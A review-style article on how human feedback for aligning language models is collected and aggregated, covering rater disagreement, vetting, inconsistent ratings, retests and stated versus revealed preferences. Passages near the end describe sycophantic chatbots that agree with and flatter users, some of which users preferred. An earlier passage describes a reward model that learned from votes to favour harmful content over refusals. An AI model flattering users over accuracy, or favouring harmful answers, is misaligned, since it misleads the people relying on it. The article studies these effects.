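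Some preferences, such as for direct and relevant answers, appeared in every dataset, but others reversed from one dataset to another. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, the largest effect of any feature there. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF. A developer who merges these datasets, as many do, trains on contradictory preferences with no record of the setting each came from.

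The seven datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their raters, so the comparison can't show which of these caused a reversal. Individual features can also be misread. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability reduced an answer's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggested that this was because sustainability had nothing to do with what people had asked. A reward model could still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability even where they are relevant.

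LMArena also provides the clearest evidence in favour of vetting. Its voters often preferred harmful content to a correct refusal. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on these votes, and it chose correctly in only 8.9% of the safety tests in a standard benchmark, where guessing would score 25%. When they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest signs of this pattern and trained again, the score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other abilities. That score is still poor, but the improvement shows how much harm a small set of votes can do.

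To isolate the effect of the raters, researchers have to show different people the same material. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues drew on one set of 1,761 prompts and answers about gender-related subjects for all 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, and about three people rated each answer. Raters of the same answer differed by at least one point on a five-point scale in 85% of cases. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.

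The team then trained seven language models on feedback from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than those trained on men's, by 0.035 on the study's scale. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, so the choice of group mattered, but much less than whether the models had this training at all. Raters also disagreed a great deal within each group. On a measure where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance, agreement about toxicity was only 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men, so a rater's gender is a poor guide to that person's judgments.

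How the team handled disagreement had a larger effect than which group it chose:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

Removing disputed items was by far the worst option, perhaps partly because it left very little data. Raters fully agreed on only about 15% of the answers. But averaging also reduces the data, to one label per answer, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. The models seem to have benefited more from information about how strongly people felt overall, which an average retains, than from information about individual disagreement.

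Ali and colleagues also measured success by having another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rate how toxic the results were. Its ratings agreed with human experts' ratings 85% of the time. But the researchers chose lower toxicity as a goal, and a model can become less toxic without coming closer to what any particular participant expected.

### What are raters for?

Whether vetting is a mistake depends on what a developer wants raters to do. Coyne distinguishes three roles, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

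Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. If a company wants its assistant to sound neutral and formal, a rater who prefers exclamation marks is doing the job wrong. The company can test candidate raters against its own answers, correct them, and drop those who keep disagreeing with it. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, partly because OpenAI selected raters for agreement with its researchers.

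When raters supply evidence that developers don't already have, the right way to vet them depends on the subject. For a question about medication doses, developers should look for expertise, and agreement among experts is a good sign. For a question about what a community finds offensive, developers are trying to measure the spread of opinion. Removing raters with unusual views would distort that measurement, as a pollster would distort a poll by discarding the answers of people who support small parties.

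On the authority view, raters have a right to help decide how a system behaves, even if they know no more than its designers. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" and suggests this role for political controversies, such as whether a model should say who won a disputed election or decline to answer. A single rater doesn't have this right, but a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the company agrees to be bound by their decisions. Screening raters for agreement with the company removes the independence that their authority depends on.

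Confusion between these roles can spoil the data. OpenAI told raters to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but Coyne points out that a rater could read this as asking for company policy, personal opinion or community standards. A dataset may then mix all three, and some apparent disagreement about answers may arise because raters understood the question differently. A company can also mislead the public if it selects raters who share its judgement and then presents its system as reflecting outside judgement. Coyne proposes collecting feedback on different qualities separately, with suitable raters for each. This would cost more, and it doesn't settle how to weigh the results when they conflict.

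None of the three roles quite fits individual alignment, in which the system serves the same person who gives the feedback. The closest role is providing evidence about preferences, with a population of one. Agreement with other people then doesn't affect whether a judgement is valid. A developer would still have reason to check that the person was paying attention, and might separately refuse to act on some preferences, such as a wish for harmful content.

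### Can careful sampling recover what users expect?

Kraus and Kroll, who work at Cisco, defend the careful collection of ratings. They accept that some disagreement is informative, but object to keeping all of it, because every dataset also contains errors from misread instructions, fatigue and wrong clicks. They instead sort tasks by how subjective they are. Counting how often a name occurs in a document has one right answer, so disagreement is error. Classifying an ambiguous image leaves some room for reasonable disagreement. Identifying sexist language draws on people's experience and beliefs, so a range of answers is expected.

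For subjective tasks, they recommend short sessions, practice rounds and small pilot studies to find confusing instructions. They also warn against defining everything in advance. In one study, UCLA researchers wrote such strict rules for classifying violence on television that their raters agreed closely, but the labels matched few viewers' idea of violence. The rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of comic home recordings, in the same category as a crime drama. A team should instead let raters use their ordinary understanding of a word, and should recruit a large enough sample that represents the system's users.

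Kraus and Kroll illustrate the method with a choice between two filters for a company's question-answering assistant, both meant to block questions that could lead to inappropriate or biased answers. On 7,795 questions from PRISM, one filter blocked 988 that the other allowed. They took 50 of these and asked people whether each one called for an answer based on opinion or personal values. Eighty people passed an attention check, and about 16 judged each question. Most questions got an average score towards "yes", so the researchers chose the stricter filter.

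The study gave the company a better basis for its decision than the developers' intuition would have. But its participants were paid workers from the recruitment site Prolific, matched to the assistant's actual users on characteristics such as education, language and country. They judged whether a question was subjective, not whether an assistant should refuse it. Someone might recognise a question about religion as a matter of values and still want an answer. Agreement was low, at 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance, and the researchers averaged the responses. Averaging recovers a population's typical expectation, which is reasonable when a company has to install one filter for everybody, but people who disagreed may get a filter they don't want.

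Xu and colleagues use the term human label variation for legitimate disagreement between raters, as distinct from mistakes. Researchers once discarded this variation as noise, then began to use it because it could make models perform better. Xu and colleagues argue that it should be preserved as an end in itself because it reflects the diversity of human values. They ask dataset builders to recruit from a clearly defined population, publish each person's judgements, and collect ratings and other feedback as well as choices between two answers.

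Both positions call for representative samples and for better instructions to reduce error. They differ on whether an average is enough when it performs nearly as well as keeping all the ratings, as it did in the toxicity experiment. Someone who values disagreement because it improves a model can accept the average to save resources. Xu and colleagues would still object that the individual views had disappeared, though they accept that preserving those views takes more resources and that separating real variation from error remains difficult in practice.

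Even if variation is valuable in itself, a developer still has to decide what to do with the LMArena votes for harmful content. Many of those votes were probably sincere, so a developer who reverses them is overruling people rather than correcting their mistakes. Xu and colleagues draw a comparison with courts, which issue one binding decision but publish the dissenting opinions. Similarly, a developer could train a model to refuse dangerous requests but keep the original votes in the dataset, with a record of who cast them.

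## Does the same person judge the same answer the same way twice?

A record of who gave each judgement is useful only if the judgement reflects something lasting about that person. Suppose someone prefers answer a to answer b eight times out of ten. A developer who asks once has a one-in-five chance of recording a preference for b, the answer this person usually rejects.

Pooling raters' choices solves part of this problem. Random errors shrink the gaps between scores but don't change their order. If 90% of raters prefer answer a, but each choice has a 20% chance of being reversed, the recorded split is 74 to 26, and the Bradley-Terry gap falls from 2.2 to 1.0. The reward model then learns a strong preference as a mild one. If the errors are biased in one direction, adding raters doesn't remove the bias, and the order of the scores can change too.

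Inconsistent judgements affect a model of one person more, because it can't average over many people. If it learns from 20 of this person's choices, about four will be untypical, and the model may learn them as the person's taste. A rater ID can't explain why the person judged differently on two days, since the ID is the same on both. Werner and colleagues could take this as a reason to record something about the moment of judgement, such as where the person looked. That would help only if the change in judgement has a cause that the recorded data capture.

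### Why an answer may not reflect a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check whether raters' responses are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on sixty years of behavioural research into how people answer questions.

A non-attitude is a response from someone who has no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, after finding that people's answers to the same survey questions correlated only weakly over time on several political issues. Later researchers suggested that people answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A rater who has to score a chatbot's "Hi there!" from 1 to 100 may also have no opinion but give a score anyway.

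A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic developed this idea. A classic example is the preference reversal, in which people choose A over B but score B higher on a numerical scale. The preference may be real at the time, but it doesn't hold when the question is asked differently.

People can also interpret a criterion differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another practical. Each could be perfectly consistent, so repeating the question won't reveal that their interpretations differ.

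In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) re-examined part of HH-RLHF and found signs of this. They traced 29% of their annotators' disagreements to different criteria, such as preferring a direct answer or a follow-up question, and another 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion. In some pairs, both answers were harmful or irrelevant, but the original raters had to pick one because they had no "both are bad" option, so the form can produce non-attitudes.

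### Inconsistent scores in two datasets

To see how common the problem is, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. One was PRISM, in which participants score chatbot answers from 1 to 100. The other was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Ghafouri's team identified similar prompts with an embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (20%), and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 were (36%).

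In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the answer and the model that wrote it were all identical. The researchers sorted these cases by hand:

| Classification | Cases | Example | One rater's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A greeting and an offer of help | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
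| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection | 63, 85 |

The overall counts probably overstate how inconsistently people judge. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs involved the same prompt and the same answer word for word. In the rest, the two answers may have deserved different scores. The 673 PluriHarms cases come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other. In the three pairs they considered equivalent, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%.

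It is debatable whether the prompts were equivalent. Two of them used different technical language to ask how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one rater scored them 100 and 0. But their average scores also differed by 15 points, which suggests that many raters saw a difference the researchers had discounted.

The researchers also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs. This is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20%, but it is close to the 55% they found in a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs. That pool probably includes different answers to the same prompt, which participants had good reason to score differently.

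The inconsistent share also depends on the threshold. When the team replaced the 15-point threshold with twice each rater's usual variation, in a similarly wide pool, the share fell from 54% to 21% in PRISM and from 37% to 15% in PluriHarms.

Some of the 44 exact repeats, which look like the strongest evidence, may not come from separate occasions. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) explain in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that after the opening turn, participants score two answers from the same model side by side. If the model produces the same text twice, the pair counts as an exact repeat even though both copies were on one screen. In one published example, the chatbot responds to a user's thanks and mentions its tips on investing money, a reply unlikely to recur word for word in another conversation. The two copies were scored 100 and 50, which might mean only that the rater didn't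 bother to score the second. PRISM's sliders also show no number, so participants can't deliberately repeat an earlier score, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the scale adds noise within a person's ratings.

The classification relies on the researchers' judgement. They put all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, under non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference anyone might hold about them. They accept that a missing preference and a very unstable one can produce identical scores. They looked only at cases already selected for inconsistency, so the 57% doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. Only four of the 44 cases concerned values, the area Ghafouri and colleagues consider most important for alignment.

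### What happens when developers remove inconsistent raters?

PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured each rater's consistency indirectly. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme, the team then calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in random sets of that rater's scores

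For example, if a rater's scores have a variance of 200 within a theme and 800 in random sets of the same size, the ratio is 0.25. A ratio of 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. Most raters averaged below 1, with no clear divide between good and bad raters.

The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. To test how this could affect training labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful, with a score of 50 as the cutoff. They report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

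Their appendix gives a smaller number for that filter alone. Keeping only the more consistent half of raters changed the labels of 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and keeping only the less consistent half changed 11. The published figure seems to be the sum of the two, 28 prompts or 18.7%. The researchers don't report how many labels would change with a random half of the raters. Some would, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts.

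More seriously, the ratio measures the spread of scores across different prompts. A rater who gives every prompt about child abuse nearly 100 will have a low ratio on that theme, while one who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones will have a higher ratio and a lower average. This may explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering would improve a trained reward model.

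Age, gender, education, politics and psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in the ratio, so a company couldn't solve the problem by recruiting different people. In the team's statistical model, themes accounted for about half of the remaining variation and individual raters for about a ninth. If that holds elsewhere, looking for themes that people judge inconsistently would help developers more than looking for inconsistent raters.

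General carelessness is unlikely to explain why raters are inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistency persists among people who passed attention checks and scored clear cases consistently, and that it varies with wording and subject. However, a brief lapse of attention on a single item would look just like a non-attitude.

A more technical objection is that statisticians already have noise models with separate error rates for each rater and item. The researchers agree that such models might fit the data but argue that different failures need different remedies. A developer should discard a non-attitude, improve the question that produced a constructed preference, and keep a genuine view even if it is unsettled. They add that the inconsistent raters tended to be lenient, whereas standard models treat errors as symmetric.

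The point about remedies is good, but scores alone rarely show which remedy applies. Leniency is less of a problem for the noise models, since they can include an adjustment for how strictly each rater scores.

### What do planned retests show?

Deliberately asking the same person the same question again gives cleaner evidence, but researchers seldom do it. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a search of more than 80,000 language-processing papers, of which only 56 reported whether raters agreed with their own earlier judgements. Research on people's general priorities for AI has the same gap. For instance, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) measured them only once.

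*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides the closest test to ordinary chatbot feedback. People compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called their preferred answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

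This limits how well any model can predict people's choices. If someone picks their usual favourite with probability p each time, two choices match with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

A match rate of 68% gives p = 0.8, so even a perfect model of that person would predict only 80% of single choices. If the person is certain about some pairs and chooses at random on others, the limit could be as low as 68%. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate. Participants could also switch to "about the same" the second time, which is a milder change than a reversal.

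Larger retests have used moral choices. For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants departed from their usual choice about 10–18% of the time on controversial pairs. In the larger of the two studies, they did so 1% of the time or less on uncontroversial pairs. Participants in that study were also asked to confirm each choice, and they went back to it in fewer than 2% of trials, so wrong clicks explain little of the instability.

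Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the order and layout shuffled. Participants departed from their usual choice 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. Someone choosing at random would do so 34–38% of the time, because the "usual choice" is whichever patient that person picked more often. Choices were less stable on pairs that involved more trade-offs and among people who weighed more factors. On the least stable pair, participants made their usual choice about 80% of the time, which is roughly what the chatbot retest implies.

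Some judgements are much steadier. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pair again after a substantial delay and in reverse order, their scores changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Judging similarity doesn't require deciding which answer is better, so this fits the kidney results, in which instability grew as the choice became harder.

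Unstable judgements affect both personal and pooled models. Keswani and colleagues trained small neural networks on each participant's own choices and fine-tuned GPT-2, an older language model, on all participants' choices. For one type of personal network, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the group with the least stable judgements than in the group with the most stable. For the pooled model, it was 5 points higher. The personal networks made fewer errors than the pooled model in every group. But they were a different kind of model and trained on a larger share of each person's data, so pooling may not be the only reason the results differ.

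Developers could easily miss the problem. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping some of the preferred and rejected answers. Randomly swapping 10% of pairs reduced accuracy on held-out pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive to swaps. It halved with about 16% of pairs swapped for a small model and about 33% for a larger one.

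Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores harmed the model far more than reversing them on the 30% with the widest gaps. This is worrying because people's judgments are least consistent on close calls. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, which teaches the model the opposite preference, whereas unsure raters would get many of those labels right by chance.

### When should a developer ignore a change of mind?

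A person may answer differently on Thursday than on Monday because they are tired, or because Monday's questions made them think. Keswani and colleagues found that many of their steadier participants relied on fewer factors as the sessions went on. The developer should trust the earlier choices if fatigue was the cause, but the later choices are better if these people were working out what mattered to them. The developer can't tell which happened from the choices alone, because they look the same in both cases.

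In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), who apply voting theory to AI, warn against correcting such effects too readily. They question whether the "true" values behind people's inconsistent answers correspond to anything real. They also ask whether a correction might remove valuable information, or whether someone might abuse it to get rid of inconvenient feedback. For example, the PluriHarms filter keeps only the consistent raters, which produces a stricter standard of harm, and a company that wanted a stricter standard could present the filter as routine quality control.

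Developers can at least measure how inconsistent their raters are. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each rater 5–8% of the items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They also recommend an "unsure" option, so that people without a preference don't have to invent one. Repeats would show how often people change their answers but not why, so Keswani and colleagues propose also asking people for their reasons and, in some cases, pointing out their inconsistencies to them.

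People's reasons can be unreliable too. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers and then explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report the swap 91% of the time, and many justified a choice they had never made. One praised a false statement about Lucifer and the morning star as "specific and accurate". But some explanations matched the participant's original choice, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. The experiment tested whether people notice a substitution, and someone who misses one might still pick the same answer if asked again.

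## Do people reward in answers what they say they want?

Developers could also ask people what they want from an assistant. Chatbot makers already do this with custom instructions, which let users describe how the assistant should behave. These descriptions are stated preferences, while revealed preferences are shown through people's choices or ratings. If the two matched, a short questionnaire could supply much of the personal context that pooled ratings leave out. Wu's participants often justified choices they had never made, but they might still have known what they liked in general.

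In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Zihan Chen, Lei Nico Zheng and Di Zhu tested this with data from PRISM. They compared the survey responses of 1,396 people with the scores those people gave to 29,347 answers.

### What did the ratings reward?

The analysis covered seven of the survey's eight qualities, leaving out personalisation. Average importance ratings ranged from 54 out of 100 for fit with a person's own values to 90 for helpfulness. Many people rated several qualities near the top of the scale, so the researchers mainly used relative priorities, which show how far a person rated each quality above or below their own average rating.

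To avoid comparing raw scores between people, Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared only answers that the same person had scored for the same prompt. If someone gives three answers 80, 60 and 40, the differences from the average are +20, 0 and −20. A harsher rater who gives them 50, 30 and 10 produces the same differences. The researchers then fitted this equation:

score = conversation effect + sum of (weight × text feature) + model effect + position effect + error

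The conversation effect accounts for everything the answers to one prompt have in common. The next two effects account for which model wrote an answer and where it appeared on the screen. Each weight is the change in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a feature.

A program computed twelve features from the text of each answer. Seven were proxies for the surveyed qualities. For example, the factuality proxy counted numbers and capitalised words. The other five measured length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise or validate the user, and refusals or disclaimers, none of which the survey had asked about.

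| Feature | In the survey? | Rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Proxy for helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Proxy for fluency | +1.58 |
| Caution phrases | Proxy for safety | +0.05 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | No | −2.14 |

The model and screen position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in scores within conversations. Adding the seven proxies raised this to 22.6%, adding the five unsurveyed features instead raised it to 23.1%, and adding both sets raised it to 25.6%. The features the survey omitted were therefore at least as informative as the proxies for those it included.

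The result for length needs some caution because PRISM dates from late 2023, capped the length of answers, and had a median answer of only 57 words. People who preferred 80 words to 40 might not want a 500-word answer to be longer.

### The lens model of judgement

Stated priorities hardly matched the ratings when the researchers used the text proxies. If a person's priority for a quality was one standard deviation higher, the weight on its proxy was only 0.09 points higher on average (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25).

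Either people don't know what they reward, or the proxies poorly measure what people had in mind. The lens model, which the psychologist Kenneth Hammond applied to clinicians' judgements in 1955, explains how the second could happen. Readers usually can't see directly whether an answer is factual, so they infer it from visible cues, such as length or specific detail, and score the answer on that impression. A survey question about factuality concerns the impression, while a program that counts words measures the cues. Someone could reward every answer that seems factual to them and still show no preference for numbers and capitalised words.

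PRISM participants also rated how well their preferred answer performed on each quality. The count of numbers and capitalised words was almost unrelated to perceived factuality, and caution phrases were unrelated to perceived safety. However, they rated longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu therefore measured each quality in three ways. The last column shows how many points the weight on a quality rose, on average, when a person's stated priority for it was one standard deviation higher.

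| Measure of a quality | How the researchers built it | Match with stated priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | One feature chosen to fit the survey wording | 0.00 |
| Weighted mix | All twelve features, weighted by how well they predict perceived quality | 0.33 |
| Others' perceptions | Other participants' average view of the model that wrote the answer | 0.85 |

To avoid circularity, the researchers built the weighted mix and the perception measure from one half of the participants and tested them on the other half. Only others' perceptions gave a clear match. The weighted mix fell in between, but its interval included zero once the researchers allowed for uncertainty in how they had built it.

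The match also seems specific to each quality. For example, people who said they cared about factuality gave somewhat higher scores to models that other people had found factual. When the researchers instead paired each priority with perceptions of a different quality, the average effect fell from 0.93 (with the perception measure tested alone) to −0.06.

This supports questionnaires less than it may seem to, because others' perceptions describe a model's general reputation for a quality, not the answer on the screen. An average over many raters is also a steadier measure than a word count, which could explain part of its advantage. And the effect is small compared with the 5.56 points for length.

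People's requests for shorter answers predicted how much weight they gave length, but their relative priorities from the survey did not. PRISM participants could write comments after each conversation, and simple text rules found that 7% had asked at least once for shorter answers and 24% for longer ones. For each standard deviation increase in how often people asked for shorter answers in their other conversations, they gave length 0.78 points less weight. The effect was 0.68 points when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. The text rules caught only about a fifth of the requests that a human coder recognised, so the link may differ for people who hint at what they want.

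### Do people differ, or do six conversations reveal too little?

The researchers next tested whether information about a person helps predict their choices. They held out one conversation at a time for each of the 1,309 people with at least four conversations, and predicted which of its answers the person had scored higher. A pooled model was right for 65.8% of pairs.

| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
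|---|---|
| Add comments on length and formatting from other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add the person's past liking for particular models | +0.13 |
| Add survey priorities, with others' perceptions | +0.02 |
| Add the person's own feature weights | −0.02 |
| Add survey priorities, with text features | −0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Use a stronger pooled model with no personal information | +1.11 |

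A gain of 0.13 points is about one more correct pair in every 770, while the stronger pooled model got about one more in every 90. That model used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and can learn how features interact. A developer with this much data would gain more by improving the pooled model.

The data suggest that people differ in what they want from answers. The researchers estimated an average weight on length of 0.23 and a standard deviation between people of 0.17, on a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their scores. If the weights follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people have weights between 0.06 and 0.40, and about 9% prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. Five of the twelve features, including refusals and coherence, showed stable differences between people, while relevance to the prompt showed almost none.

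Any one person's weights are hard to measure from a median of six conversations. When the researchers split each person's conversations into random halves and estimated the weights from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. They then simulated people who differed by the estimated amounts, and the correlation for length was 0.04. Doubling the differences between people raised it only to 0.13. A correlation as low as 0.02 is therefore to be expected from this amount of data, whether or not people differ.

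The best interpretation is that people differ in stable ways, but six conversations are too few to show how a particular person differs. The evidence for stable differences depends on the statistical model, since a method with fewer assumptions gave an interval for length that included zero. It is also unclear how much more data would be enough. With five or more earlier conversations, using a person's past preferences for particular models improved accuracy by 0.32 points, but the interval ran from −0.17 to 0.79.

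The weight on length also varied as much between one person's conversations as between people. This fits Werner and colleagues' view that the situation matters as well as the person, but it doesn't show that gaze could reveal the difference.

### Readers' tastes and their choices

A longer record of each person's choices might make these differences easier to find. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked 60 readers about their reading habits, favourite genres and the qualities they value in a text. Each reader then chose one passage from each of 100 pairs. The passages were about 150 words long, and most were human-written fiction or poetry. Only 600 of the 2,000 pairs included a text by an AI model. Readers of the same pairs agreed only slightly, with an agreement score of 0.14, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

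The best model trained on a single reader's choices predicted 75.8% of that reader's other choices, but this figure is too high. The team tested each model on no more than ten pairs after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best result. Random guesses, made independently in each round, would score about 74% by this method. Results from real training rounds resemble each other, so picking the best one inflates the score less. A simpler method that didn't pick its best round this way reached about 62%.

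OpenAI's o4-mini correctly predicted 61.4% of readers' choices when its only information about them was their survey answers and demographics. It did equally well with a written profile that another language model had inferred from 90 of the reader's choices, and having both didn't help. Some of this accuracy may come from general patterns in what readers like, because o4-mini also predicted majority preferences fairly well with no information about the readers. Chung and colleagues do not report how well it predicted individual choices without that information, so the survey's own contribution is unknown.

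### When people write instructions for an AI agent

Economists have run a more direct comparison, using choices between lotteries instead of AI answers. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They then made 13 new choices themselves, and the researchers compared these with the agent's predictions.

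| Information given to the agent | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written prompt | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| A prompt that an AI model wrote from those choices | 73% |

Two well-chosen past choices were enough to match the written prompt's accuracy. The AI-written prompts succeeded, which shows that words can describe these preferences adequately, but that people have trouble finding the right ones. The AI-written prompts were also more than six times as long. Participants were poor at judging which method suited them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate method, which was not reliably better than chance. Written prompts still worked better than past choices for 28% of people.

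The merits of a text can be harder to describe than a lottery, which has only a few prizes and probabilities. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how well written criteria capture preferences across 2.8 million texts, using signals such as votes, prizes and acceptances. They compared models that learned directly from the texts with models that were given only scores on the criteria. The criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, but only 61–85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The method measures preferences that groups share and counts individual taste as noise, so a single reader's taste could be easier or harder to describe.

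### Do people want an assistant that disagrees with them?

Many people ask for accuracy, but they may not enjoy being corrected. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy questions with one of four versions of a chatbot, and another 198 received feedback on emails they had written. Under repeated challenges in a separate test, the version instructed to put accuracy before agreement gave accurate answers 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the unmodified model and 8.7% for a version told to agree with users. But participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

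This is only indirect evidence of a gap between stated and revealed preferences. The researchers took their evidence that people want truthfulness from an earlier survey of different people. Their own participants also discussed matters of opinion, such as a four-day working week, where resisting a user's view isn't the same as being right.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a neutral chatbot, a challenging one, and a sycophantic one that tended to please and agree with them. When they chose one to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. Participants were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. But participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) slightly preferred an ordinary chatbot to one made more sycophantic, and Naveed and Fain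 found no significant difference in ratings between their unmodified and sycophantic versions.

### Why do stated and revealed preferences differ?

Poor self-insight is one explanation, and the lottery experiment supports it, since people wrote less informative descriptions than an AI model did from the same choices. PRISM can't show whether this explanation holds for AI answers, because researchers would first need reliable estimates of people's actual weights, and six conversations don't provide them.

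Mismatched measures explain part of the gap in PRISM, since the match improved when the researchers used other people's perceptions. The survey's words are also ambiguous, so the same score can stand for different wishes. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) studied the short descriptions that 1,500 PRISM participants wrote of their ideal assistant. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views.

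Preferences also depend on context. Many of the same participants distinguished between what an assistant should do by default and what it should do on request. The effect of length on ratings was 1.68 points larger in conversations about controversial subjects than in unguided ones. A single statement that someone likes short answers would be wrong for some of their conversations, even if it was accurate on average.

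These explanations can all be true at once. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest an experiment that would better distinguish between them, in which people state abstract and concrete preferences about the same qualities and then judge answers that differ in controlled ways.

### What follows for custom instructions and preference settings?

Settings that ask about visible properties, such as length, look more promising than sliders for broad ideals such as factuality. A request for short answers gives the assistant something definite to do, while almost everyone wants factual answers. However, the PRISM evidence comes from comments people made after seeing answers, so asking in advance might work less well.

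People should also be able to change settings for different tasks. Major chatbot providers offer custom instructions, memory of past chats, preset styles and fields for personal details, according to *Offscript* (2025). In the user study *From Prompting to Partnering* (2025), several participants wanted separate settings for each chat or type of conversation, and one suggested a length control beside the input box. These options would let people correct a general preference when it doesn't fit.

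A developer could instead show a new user several pairs of answers, infer a description of their taste from their choices, and let them edit it. Ellis and Huang's results make this worth trying, but lotteries are much simpler than chatbot answers. The developer should test how well the resulting profile predicts choices that were not used to infer it, and compare it with a strong pooled model, because the PRISM survey priorities seemed relevant but did not improve predictions.

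A person's instructions sometimes conflict with their past choices. When Ellis and Huang gave an agent both, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the written prompt in 67% of conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Past choices were the better predictor on average, but prediction isn't the only consideration, because a user who asks for blunt criticism and then rates praise higher may still want the criticism.

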